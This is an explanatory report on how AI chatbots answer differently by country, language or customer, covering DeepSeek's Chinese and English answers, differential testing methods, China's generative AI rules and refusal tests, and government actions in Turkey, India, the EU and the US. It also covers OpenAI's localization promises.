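# AI models that answer differently by country, and how researchers test for it

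## What can differ between countries, and what a comparison can show

Jurisdiction-specific behavior is a difference in an AI model's answers that results from a country's law, a government's order, or an agreement between a government and the company behind the model. These models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to answer almost any question. Most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Answers can also vary between countries for reasons unrelated to law. For example, a model may have learned from little text in one language, or from text in another that repeats a government's vocabulary. Researchers look for these differences with differential tests, in which they ask the same question under two conditions that differ in one respect and compare the answers.

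### DeepSeek in Chinese and in English

In January 2025 a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek gained a huge following worldwide. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, observed that many people outside China were encountering Chinese censorship for the first time. Germany's international broadcaster, Deutsche Welle (DW), then questioned the chatbot in two languages for its article *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?* (2025).

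DW asked the chatbot whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. In Chinese, it answered that the island has always been an inseparable part of China. In English, it wrote 662 words contrasting Taiwan's own government, military and democratic institutions with its lack of wide diplomatic recognition. Seconds later, it replaced that answer with a suggestion to discuss something else. DW then asked four more political questions about Taiwan. In Chinese, the chatbot ignored three and answered the fourth, about political parties, with slogans. In English, it answered all four at length but deleted the answer about parties within two seconds.

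The Chinese and English answers differed just as much on harmless subjects. A request for travel tips in Chinese produced one paragraph that began with Taiwan's place in China and ended with friendship across the strait, while the same request in English produced a 600-word guide. The Chinese description of Taiwan's geography presented Yushan, the island's highest mountain, as the highest peak in "Eastern China".

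However, the service gave no answer in either language about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown or President Xi Jinping. A comparison between languages therefore shows no difference on two of the subjects that the service restricted most heavily. The service also deleted answers less consistently than the political stakes would suggest. An English answer that attributed the artist Ai Weiwei's ban to his criticism of the Communist Party apparently stayed on the screen, since DW doesn't mention it being deleted.

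DW attributes the chatbot's evasions to the regulations Chinese chatbots operate under. This is plausible, but the test could not establish it. DW does not say which country its testers were in or how often they repeated a question, and every question was about China or Taiwan.

### Five things that vary

Five things can change when people in different countries question a chatbot. DW deliberately changed one of them, the language.

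| What varies | Meaning | In DW's test |
|---|---|---|
| User's location | The country from which the question appears to come | Not reported |
| Language | The language of the question | Chinese and English |
| Access route | The way the user reaches the model: the developer's app, its API (explained below), another company's server, or a downloaded copy | DeepSeek's own chatbot |
| Developer's home country | The seat of the company that trained the model | China |
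| Subject country | The country the question is about | China or Taiwan |

In ordinary use, the five conditions change together, which is why people confuse them. A student in Shanghai is likely to ask a Chinese company's app about Chinese history in Chinese, while a student in Chicago is likely to ask an American company's app about American history in English. If one gets a full answer and the other a refusal, the comparison can't show which of the five conditions caused the difference, because all of them differ at once.

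Larger studies vary several of the five. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found refusals and omissions everywhere, but mostly on matters that concern the developer's domestic audience. This pattern links the behavior to the combination of the developer's home country and the subject country. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) compared political bias in two languages, using questions on American and Chinese issues, and noted that there was little evidence on variation between languages.

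The country a question is about can matter in another way. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a July 2026 report from Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions. The report concerns models that censor criticism of governments that restrict free expression.

Comparisons between languages need particular care, because a difference may have nothing to do with any government. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent sensitive queries in 13 languages to 15 models from 12 countries. They counted an answer as evasive if it left out, deflected or distorted what the user asked, and found evasive answers more often in Zulu than in German. They could only speculate about the reason, and suggested incomplete training data or intentional bias.

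### The parts of a chatbot service

Several parts of a chatbot together produce its answer, and any of them can contain a restriction.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine which words it produces. Some developers publish them as open weights, so anyone with suitable machines can run the model without using the developer's service.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the service places before the user's question and that the user doesn't see. A company can rewrite it in an afternoon, without retraining the model.

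A filter is a separate program that checks questions before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. It can block a text or replace it with a stock phrase.

The API is the interface that programs use to send questions to the model. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model usually uses the API, and it may get different answers from those in the developer's own app. According to *System prompts*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the company's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and updates to this prompt do not apply to the API.

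These parts help explain what DW saw. A language model writes its answer piece by piece and cannot remove text that is already on the user's screen. The English answers that disappeared after two seconds therefore point to a filter that checked the text after the model wrote it. The Chinese slogans could have come from the weights or from a system prompt, and testing the chatbot alone cannot show which.

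Researchers can test whether a restriction lies in a model's weights by running a downloaded copy, which works without the company's filter and system prompt. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1 model, found that the version for local use still refuses requests on sensitive Chinese topics, so at least part of the restriction must lie in the weights. A company can apply a filter to users in one country only, whereas a restriction in published weights is present wherever people copy them.

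### Where differential testing comes from

The method is older than chatbots. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL used it to test compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. A computer can generate millions of test programs, but nobody can work out by hand what each one should print. So the engineers ran the same program through several compilers and compared the results. If all the compilers finished and agreed, the system discarded the test. If one gave a different result, the difference might be a bug, and a person had to examine it.

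A disagreement between two compilers was only a candidate for a bug, because they can disagree and both be right. The standard for the C programming language lets compiler makers choose how to handle some operations. Other differences, such as rounding errors, were real but trivial, and the engineers removed them by having the test programs print fewer digits. A disagreement also doesn't show which compiler is wrong. Most of the bugs found at DIGITAL were in the compilers the engineers had brought in for comparison.

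One of McKeeman's practices that carries over well to chatbots is reduction. After finding a difference, his system removed a statement from the test program or simplified a constant, ran the test again, and kept the change if the problem remained. This shrank programs of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines. DW did something similar by hand when it replaced "Xi Jinping" with "China" in its questions and sometimes got an answer, which suggests that the name triggered the block.

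He also drew attention to what he called forgotten inputs, the settings and configuration files that surround a program. They affect its behavior, so a tester has to treat them as part of the input. For a chatbot, they include the user's country, the account and the system prompt, so two people who type the same sentence may be giving the service different inputs.

*Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes a later form of differential testing at Google, where engineers run one input through two versions of the same software. Testing a chatbot under two conditions is more like this than like comparing different compilers. But a chatbot may word its answer differently each time, even when nothing else has changed, so researchers need to repeat questions and ask control questions (harmless ones of similar form) to learn how much disagreement is normal.

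### WeChat accounts and disputed borders

Researchers compared online services across countries in this way well before current chatbots. In *One App, Two Systems* (2016), the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab studied WeChat, the dominant chat app in China. WeChat kept its rules for blocking messages on its own servers, where outsiders could not read them, so the researchers took 26,821 keywords from the blocking lists of other apps used in China, sent them through WeChat, and noted which ones did not arrive. In group chats, they found 174 keywords or combinations that triggered a block. For example, WeChat blocked a message containing the Chinese terms for "six four" (the date of the Tiananmen crackdown), "student" and "democracy movement", but let each term through on its own.

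It was harder to find out whose messages WeChat filtered, because a user's location and the country of the account usually match. Citizen Lab therefore tested accounts on foreign networks. In May 2013 it used an account with a US phone number to send the name of Falun Gong, a religious group. WeChat blocked the message on a Chinese network but not on an American one, which suggested that filtering depended on the network. In December 2013 WeChat applied the same block to an account with a mainland Chinese number on a Canadian network, so the account seemed to matter instead. Early in 2014 Citizen Lab could not reproduce the blocking at all.

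By 2016, filtering had come to depend on the phone number used to register the account. WeChat filtered messages for users who had signed up with a mainland Chinese number, even when they travelled abroad or later linked a foreign number. It also no longer notified the sender or the recipient when it blocked a message.

To test website blocking, Citizen Lab ran a list of one million addresses through WeChat's built-in browser from three vantage points: a Canadian account on an American network, a Chinese account on an American network, and a Chinese account on a Chinese network. WeChat blocked 41 addresses for the Chinese account on both networks but not for the Canadian one. Because some blocks came and went, the researchers retested every difference and dropped those that did not last, preferring to miss a real difference rather than report a false one. They did not test a Canadian account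 on a Chinese network, so the website test cannot rule out that the network also has an effect.

The researchers also could not determine why filtering continued when users went abroad. It might have been a programming oversight, a side effect of keeping features such as mobile payment switched on for Chinese accounts, or a deliberate choice to keep those users under control. Comparing what users receive can also miss some practices. Citizen Lab later found that WeChat screened images and documents from accounts outside China to decide what to censor for Chinese accounts, as the South China Morning Post reported in *WeChat surveils international accounts to decide what to censor for Chinese users*. The foreign users would not have noticed this screening.

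*MapWatch* (Soeller, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016) collected the versions of Google's and Bing's online world maps for 250 countries and territories every week. It found seven disputes in which the border shown depended on which country's version was viewed. On Google Maps, Russian users saw a solid line between Crimea and Ukraine, Ukrainian users saw no line, and everyone else saw a dashed one.

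Most of the work was deciding which differences counted. The first comparison of Google's versions found 24 places where the images did not match, but only 15 involved a border. Many of the rest were differences in place names, such as a city's name in the local language. Location and language are also hard to separate in such a service, because a company can guess a user's country from the internet address, the computer's language setting or a phone's sensors. Soeller and colleagues could not determine which of these Google and Microsoft used.

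Soeller and colleagues also could not always tell whether real users saw the maps they collected, because they requested each country's Google map through the API, by country code, without sending anyone to the country. For example, a new border around South Ossetia, inside Georgia, appeared in the versions for Russia, Ukraine and Ascension Island, a South Atlantic island with fewer than a thousand residents. No law explains this combination, but Ascension's code comes first in the alphabet, and 62% of the border updates on Google Maps appeared there first. The researchers therefore suspect that Google used Ascension's version, which real users may never have seen, to try out changes.

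Law explains some of the differences in how maps draw borders, since India and China both require maps to show their territorial claims. In other cases the reason is less clear. Google had withdrawn its services from China in 2010 rather than comply with censorship, yet it still drew the South China Sea for Chinese viewers according to Beijing's claims. Soeller and colleagues could not determine whether Google did this because of a legal duty, a formal request or a wish for better relations. Microsoft, which had extensive business in China, made no such change on Bing.

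## Laws and government orders that change what models say

China's chatbot rules specify how often a model must refuse questions and how often it must answer them, and developers test their models against those rates before launch. Authorities in Turkey and India intervened only after a chatbot gave answers they objected to. Other governments have regulated labeling, their own purchases of models, or who may use a model.

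### China's Interim Measures

China's basic rules for generative AI are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Seven central government bodies, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August.

Article 2 of the Measures covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Under Article 22, a company that offers such a service only through an API is also a provider. The Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public, such as a bank that runs a model for its own staff.

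Article 4 contains the main duty on content. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. They must also keep out content that the law prohibits, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, harm to the nation's image, and "fake and harmful information". The article doesn't mention specific topics such as Taiwan or the Tiananmen crackdown, so developers have to work out which answers would harm the nation's image. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content.

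Article 14 requires providers that discover illegal content to stop generating it, remove it and report it to the authorities. Providers must also correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Authorities can punish violations with warnings, orders to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspension of the service.

Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase, but a public chatbot that discusses politics would be hard to exclude. The final text is narrower than the April 2023 draft, which required a security assessment from every provider before launch (Library of Congress, 2023).

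### The tests behind the rules

Engineers cannot measure whether a model upholds socialist values, so in February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out tests in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The document lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist values and largely repeat Article 4, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, the rights of other people, and accuracy in fields such as medicine. When developers file a service, they must assess it against the document and submit a report.

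A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), followed on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security were among the organizations that drafted it. Its main numbers are the same as those in the earlier document.

| What the developer prepares or tests | Required number |
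|---|---|
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 terms, with weekly updates |
| Questions for testing the content of answers | At least 2,000, with monthly updates |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 |
| Content test | At least 1,000 questions, with at least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Test on questions to refuse | At least 300 questions, with at least 95% refusals |
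| Test on questions to answer | At least 300 questions, with at most 5% refusals |

Some of these numbers are more binding than others. In the 2024 document, the 90% pass rate is mandatory, but the sizes of the keyword list and the 2,000-question bank are recommendations. A developer that misses a recommended size can still report full compliance, while one that misses a mandatory number has to explain why and leave the authorities to judge the result. The 2025 standard keeps the 90% rate in its main text and moves the refusal rates and the sizes to an appendix "for reference". The T in its number marks the whole standard as recommended, but authorities use it in filing and testing, which gives developers a strong reason to comply. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated both documents, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter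 parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

The 90% rate applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing, because both documents define model-generated content that way. A developer whose model gives too many forbidden answers therefore cannot pass by adding a filter and has to change the model itself. Under the 2025 standard, assessors also check the training records for evidence that the developer did this. *R1dacted* reports that a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's R1 still refuses sensitive questions. These requirements are a likely explanation, although the finding alone cannot show that DeepSeek trained the model this way to pass the test.

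The wording on refusals is less clear. The documents mention the model's refusal rate but do not specify that refusals must be the model's direct output. The 2024 document lists the duty to refuse among measures for running the service, next to the checks on what users type. The 2025 standard puts it in the section on the model's output, which suggests that the drafters expect the model itself to refuse.

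The appendix to the 2025 standard also calls for test questions in every language the service supports, such as Chinese and English, which the 2024 document does not require. If developers follow the appendix, the gap DW found between DeepSeek's Chinese and English answers should narrow on the subjects the tests cover.

The rules also restrict training data. Both documents exclude a data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". The 2024 document also bans training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The 2025 standard does not repeat this ban in its section on data sources. A model trained on little text about an event may give a thin answer even without instructions to avoid the subject, and a tester could easily mistake this for censorship by a filter.

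### One chatbot before launch

Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants to offer the mainland public a text chatbot in Chinese and English. It first drops the training data sources that fail the 5% test, then has people read a sample of 4,000 items from the remaining data. At least 3,840 of them, or 96%, must be free of illegal and unhealthy content. It also checks a tenth of all the data automatically, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

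Next, the company writes its keyword list and questions. The list must include at least 200 terms for each of the eight risks that concern socialist values and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500 terms, leaving 7,500 for the company to choose. Neither document supplies the keywords or the questions. Two companies can therefore follow the same standard and restrict different things, so a difference between two Chinese models does not show that the law treats them differently.

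In the content test, the company puts 1,000 questions to the model, and people judge the answers. At least 900 answers must contain none of the 31 risks, so a model with 880 fails. If the company added a filter that caught 80 of the 120 bad answers, users would see only 40, but the score would still be 880. The company has to train the model further and test it again. An automated check of at least 1,000 answers must also reach 90%.

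The company then tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 285 of one set of 300 questions, which might include a request for a leaflet calling for the overthrow of the socialist system. A second set has 300 questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 15 of them. These are drawn from a bank that must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so the company cannot pass by making the model refuse everything about China. If the bank had 500 questions, with the minimum of 20 on each topic, a model that refused all the history questions would refuse about 12 of the 300 and could still pass. If it also refused every question on the political system, it would refuse about 24 and probably fail.

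A short reply in official language passes both the refusal test and the content test. If a question about China's history is legitimate but sensitive, a refusal can count against the model in the first test, and a frank answer can in the second. The Chinese slogans that DW received about Taiwan fit this pattern, although neither document prescribes such wording.

Once the service is running, the company must also check what users type and employ staff to monitor the answers. Under TC260's 2024 document, it had to act against a user who entered illegal or unhealthy text three times in a row or five times in one day, for example by suspending that user's access. The 2025 standard lets companies choose the thresholds but requires them to announce these to users. Researchers who send many sensitive questions from one account could trigger such a suspension and mistake it for a refusal of their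 last question.

The 2024 document also requires the company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person in charge of legality to sign the company's own assessment of its service. The company submits the assessment report with its filing, and has to assess the service again after each important update to the model.

### Why users outside China may get the same model

The Measures cover only services offered to users in mainland China, and the Chinese term for the mainland excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. They therefore don't apply to a Chinese company that serves only users in Brazil. The 2024 definition of generative AI services covers services "to the public" "within the People's Republic of China", and the 2025 standard drops the second phrase. But a recommended standard is unlikely to extend the scope of the rules it supports. Under Article 20, the CAC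 is to have other authorities take "technical measures" against foreign services that reach the mainland and break the rules, which could include blocking them.

A developer may still find it easier to ship one restricted model everywhere. Because the 90% rate applies to direct output, much of the restriction is probably in the weights. To also offer a less restricted model, the developer would have to train it separately, then test and update both models. If the developer removed material at the start of training, changing a setting later would not restore that knowledge.

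Under the 2024 document, a company that builds a public service on someone else's model must use one that the developer has filed with the authorities. A developer that hopes for customers in China therefore has a good commercial reason to release the filed version as open weights, and people in other countries then download the same weights. A company with staff and offices in China may also prefer not to publish answers abroad that could cause it trouble in China.

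A company can apply a filter or a system prompt only in mainland China, and the Measures allow it to offer a less restricted service elsewhere. Only tests outside China can show whether a particular company does this. Researchers have run such tests and measured how often Chinese models refuse questions.

### Turkey's orders against Grok

In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some answers by Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok is built into the social network X, where it replies publicly to users who mention it. The authorities said Grok had insulted President Erdoğan, modern Turkey's founder Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account, citing national security* reported that the order covered 50 posts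 and cited national security.

The court blocked individual posts and did not require any change to the model, so Grok could have written the same answer again. At about the same time, Grok drew criticism elsewhere for antisemitic posts. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) quoted an xAI statement saying that the company had acted against hate speech and could quickly update the model. If Grok became more cautious in Turkey after the order, such an update could have been the reason. To check this, a tester would have had to ask the same questions before and after the order, in Turkey and in another country.

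In September 2025, Turkish authorities ordered a block on Grok's entire X account under Article 8/A of Internet Law No. 5651, which allows restrictions to protect national security and public order. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* noted that the order did not affect the chatbot inside X. The order could therefore have stopped people from questioning Grok in public posts but not in the chatbot. X did not enforce it.

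Turkey continued to block individual Grok posts. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* reports that the monitoring platform Expression Interrupted counted 12 blocked posts in four cases between February 2025 and August 2026. This count apparently excludes the 50 posts from July 2025. The 12 posts repeated allegations involving officials, politicians and public institutions, such as stock market manipulation and a civil service job given without the required examination. In the most recent case, in August 2026, a court blocked two posts about allegedly fake diplomas from a university linked to the wife of a lawmaker allied with the government.

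In the stock market case, an Istanbul court blocked the Grok posts along with 177 news reports, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*. The court treated the chatbot's answers like any other publication of the allegations. The lawyer Faruk Çayır warned that stopping AI systems from answering on particular subjects could amount to preventive censorship.

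### India's advisory and X's limits on images

In India, a complaint about one answer led the government to claim a say in which models people could use. In February 2024, a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that critics had accused him of policies that some experts called fascist, but it was more guarded when the user asked the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. The user had in effect run a small differential test, comparing answers about leaders of different countries. India's deputy minister for information technology, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the answer about Modi violated the country's Information Technology Rules of 2021 and its criminal code.

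On 1 March 2024 the ministry issued an advisory that cited these rules and told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Its legal force was doubtful, because the rules did not provide for such permits. After criticism from the technology industry, the ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March with one that dropped the permission requirement but still told companies to warn users that the models may be unreliable.

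The effect on Gemini is hard to isolate. On 12 March, between the two versions of the advisory, Google announced restrictions on the election questions Gemini would answer in India. But Google was introducing similar restrictions in other countries with elections that year, so a refusal in India was not necessarily a response to the advisory.

X placed one limit on Grok's images worldwide and another only in some countries. Around the turn of 2026, users had Grok undress real people, including children, in pictures, as Masnick and Bode recount in *Grok stories*. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January 2026, X announced that it would stop all users from having the Grok account edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also announced that it would geoblock the creation of images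 of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, which meant withholding the function from users in countries where such images were illegal.

X presented the geoblocking as compliance with local law, but its announcement did not list the countries where it applied, so outsiders had to find them through tests. Testing image creation from two countries could reveal the geoblocking, but testing photo editing should find no difference, because the limit on editing applied everywhere.

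### The EU's labels on AI content

A rule can also change a service in every country, in which case researchers can't detect its effect by comparing countries. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine and to make AI-generated content detectable. The European Commission's guidelines on these duties, published on 20 July, are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Companies had until 2 December to make older systems comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

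Anthropic adds a watermark, a hidden pattern that a detector can find, to text from its Claude models. Such watermarks usually work by slightly changing how often a model chooses certain words over others that would fit equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the watermark doesn't change an answer's meaning or quality, and that the company applies it "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide". The watermark also applies when people use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For some older models, it may be unreliable if a developer changes certain API settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is.

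The reason for the worldwide scope is less certain. According to the trade publication Marketing-Interactive, Anthropic said it was starting with a global rollout because it did not yet have a durable way to restrict the watermark by region. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka at first doubted that a global rollout was necessary. Companies add the watermark while the model writes, without retraining the model, so he thought they could apply it only to users in the EU.

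A reader gave Raschka a legal explanation, that Anthropic cannot know where a text will end up and that one written with Claude outside the EU may later be used inside it. If the only obstacle is technical, Anthropic may later restrict the watermark to Europe, but if it is worried about texts crossing borders, it has reason to keep marking them everywhere.

Other companies comply in different ways. The duty covers text, images, audio and video. The United Nations University noted that Anthropic has less to mark than Google because Claude does not produce audio or video natively. OpenAI attaches both metadata and watermarks to images made with ChatGPT or its API. In August 2026, Axios found that OpenAI's watermarking focused mainly on images and audio rather than text.

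Anthropic marks text everywhere, so users in Paris and Chicago should receive the same kind of watermark. To detect the effect of the EU rule, a researcher would have to compare texts from before and after the change, or from companies that responded differently.

### US rules that depend on the customer

In the United States, two orders depended on who the customer was rather than where a question came from. One was "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025 to control which language models federal agencies buy. It says these models should answer truthfully and remain ideologically neutral, and it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma they should not favor. Agencies must include these principles in their contracts, and a company can show compliance by disclosing material such as its system prompt or evaluations.

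The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public. A company can give agencies a separate system prompt or change the model for everyone. If it chooses a separate prompt, an official in Washington could get one answer at work and another at home. A test that only changes the user's country would miss this difference.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, the technology site Gizmodo reported. The order restricted who could use the models rather than what they could say. Anthropic could not immediately verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to Techzine. The withdrawal was apparently temporary, because Anthropic later included both in its list of models with watermarks.

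Anthropic could not have complied with this order through geoblocking, because a user's internet address does not reveal nationality. It would have had to block a French citizen in New York while still serving an American in Paris. Anthropic therefore withdrew access for all users, including those the order did not cover.

By the autumn of 2026, US states were also seeking changes to chatbots. Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, argued that states already have the power to restrict who can use AI and what it can do. In late September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. According to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), his demands would stop ChatGPT from offering further information after it has answered a question and from using pronouns and other language that make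 it seem human. If OpenAI did not comply, it could keep its existing models available in Florida but could not release new ones there. Floridians might then use an older model than people in Georgia and get different answers even to harmless questions.

OpenAI did not have to change anything unless the court granted this request. The lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon brought over Grok in November 2026 also require no changes unless a court orders them. Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026) described the states' allegation that weak safeguards let users create sexual images of people without their consent.

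### What outsiders can see

How far a change reaches doesn't determine how well outsiders can document it. Before testing, a researcher can look for the following public traces of a change.

| Instrument | Reach | Public trace |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Measures and standards | Duties in mainland China, with effects elsewhere if the developer ships the same weights | The rules themselves; developers do not have to publish their keywords, questions or results |
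| Turkish orders | Blocks on posts in Turkey | Rulings that monitoring groups find and publish |
| Indian advisory | India only; the ministry soon dropped the permission requirement | Both versions of the advisory and the minister's public complaint |
| X's limits on Grok images | Local for some functions, worldwide for others | The company's announcement, without a list of countries |
| US procurement order | Federal customers | The order and any contract terms that agencies release |
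| EU marking duty | Worldwide for Anthropic's models | The law, the guidelines, the company's explanation and the watermarks |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrawal for all users | Press reports and the absence of the models |

In most of these cases, outsiders can read the rule or order but cannot see which part of the service the company changed. Turkish rulings, for example, identify blocked posts but do not show whether xAI also adjusted Grok's system prompt. Private requests from officials may leave no trace. Jacob Mchangama, who directs the research organization The Future of Free Speech, found that none of the technology companies' transparency initiatives included government requests to censor AI. He proposed that companies publish a record of government attempts, including informal pressure, to censor the most popular language models, so that officials would have to defend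 their demands in public.

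## Country versions agreed with governments, and what companies disclose

A government can also influence a model's answers through an agreement with the developer, without a new law or a court order. In *Introducing OpenAI for Countries*, OpenAI (2025) offered to help partner countries build data centers and to provide their citizens with a customized ChatGPT, in coordination with the US government. It wanted ten such projects in the first phase. Outsiders know about these agreements mainly from company announcements and from people who spoke to journalists anonymously, and these sources are not equally reliable.

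### A ChatGPT for the UAE

The first partner was the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a large computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the local AI group G42 among the partners. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser, so an agreement with G42 is close to an agreement with the state.

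On 6 February 2026 the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI and G42 were building a version of ChatGPT for the UAE (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI officials said the government would use this version. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the companies would adapt the chatbot to the country's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

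That last claim comes from one person and describes what the customer wanted. It does not show that OpenAI agreed. The companies were still working out the details, and Albergotti wrote only that the finished version "may" come with content restrictions. A ban on insulting the ruler would also remove content from answers, which is different from instructing the model to add a defense of his policies.

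The companies planned to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This costs far less than training a new model. The changes would be in the fine-tuned version's weights, which outsiders could not examine unless OpenAI published them.

Amrani (2026), who reposted the start of Albergotti's article, asked why the UAE did not rely on the models it had developed. The article suggests this is because only the United States and China can build the most advanced models.

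In November 2026, OpenAI and Abu Dhabi announced more projects. UA.News' *Adnoc to deploy OpenAI frontier AI under G42 deal* reported four agreements, in public administration, energy and investment. Under one, the government is turning some regulations into a form that software can apply, so that OpenAI's models can help officials check permits. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reported that the first pilot concerns food imports, that the models run on computers in the UAE, and that officials make the final decisions. A model that checks whether food shipments meet import rules has few occasions to express a political position.

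Another, broader agreement runs for five years and is meant to bring OpenAI's Frontier platform into government, business and education. It could include an adapted chatbot, but neither report describes one.

G42's subsidiary Inception42 has also launched Seraj, an Arabic model for governments and companies. It developed Seraj with Microsoft by further training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on Arabic material about language, culture, safety and business. Seraj resembles the project that Albergotti described, but Inception42 does not call it ChatGPT or mention a political line, so it is weak evidence about what happened to the UAE's ChatGPT. None of these announcements shows whether OpenAI and G42 finished that version or dropped it.

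### Students in Estonia and iPhones in China

OpenAI itself has confirmed one localized version of ChatGPT. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published on the same day as the Semafor article, the company said it was testing a version of ChatGPT Edu, its education product, for students in Estonia. This version incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI said it was also exploring pilots with other countries but did not name the UAE. Its account describes the Estonian project as of February 2026 and gives no results.

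A school curriculum can affect a model's answers on disputed subjects, though this risk is less obvious than that of a speech restriction. For example, Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country, which Russian officials dispute. If the student version of ChatGPT gave the Estonian account more space than the regular version does, a tester would have to decide whether the difference reflected local relevance or changed the balance of facts.

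In February 2025, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that Apple would use his company's AI in iPhones sold in China. An iPhone sold in Shanghai could then run a different developer's model from one sold in Chicago. Tsai did not say which questions the phones would refuse to answer. China's Interim Measures cover such features once the public in mainland China can use them.

### What OpenAI promised about localization

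OpenAI's February post contains two groups of promises. The first applies to every use of its models, including projects under OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI said it would not allow its models to enable severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance. It ruled out "targeted or scaled" exclusion and manipulation, and the erosion of people's participation in civic life. It also promised to protect users' privacy.

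The second group applies only where OpenAI serves consumers directly, as it does with ChatGPT:

- People should have easy access to trustworthy information that is critical to their safety.
- Localization may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented".
- If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, each affected answer will state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself.
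- ChatGPT will also identify any information that OpenAI has added.

Under the second promise, an answer about a protest could use the local dialect and a more formal tone, but it should contain the same facts as answers in other countries and give them the same weight.

These promises build on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave. The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system instructions come next, then instructions from developers who use the API, then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and a model may set them aside based on context alone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places objectivity at the user level, one step above the guidelines.

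The October 2025 Spec says that localization should never override a principle above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". Objectivity is above that level, so localization should not override it unless a law requires it. In that case, the Spec promises only "further transparency" about significant changes.

In its February post, OpenAI repeats the limit on localization without the exception. It also accepts that the law may force ChatGPT to leave something out, and leaving out a fact changes the balance of an answer. The two promises are compatible only if OpenAI may omit something when the law requires it, as long as it tells the user. On this reading, the post is stricter than the Spec about disclosure, because it requires a notice in each affected answer. The post does not commit OpenAI to resisting the law.

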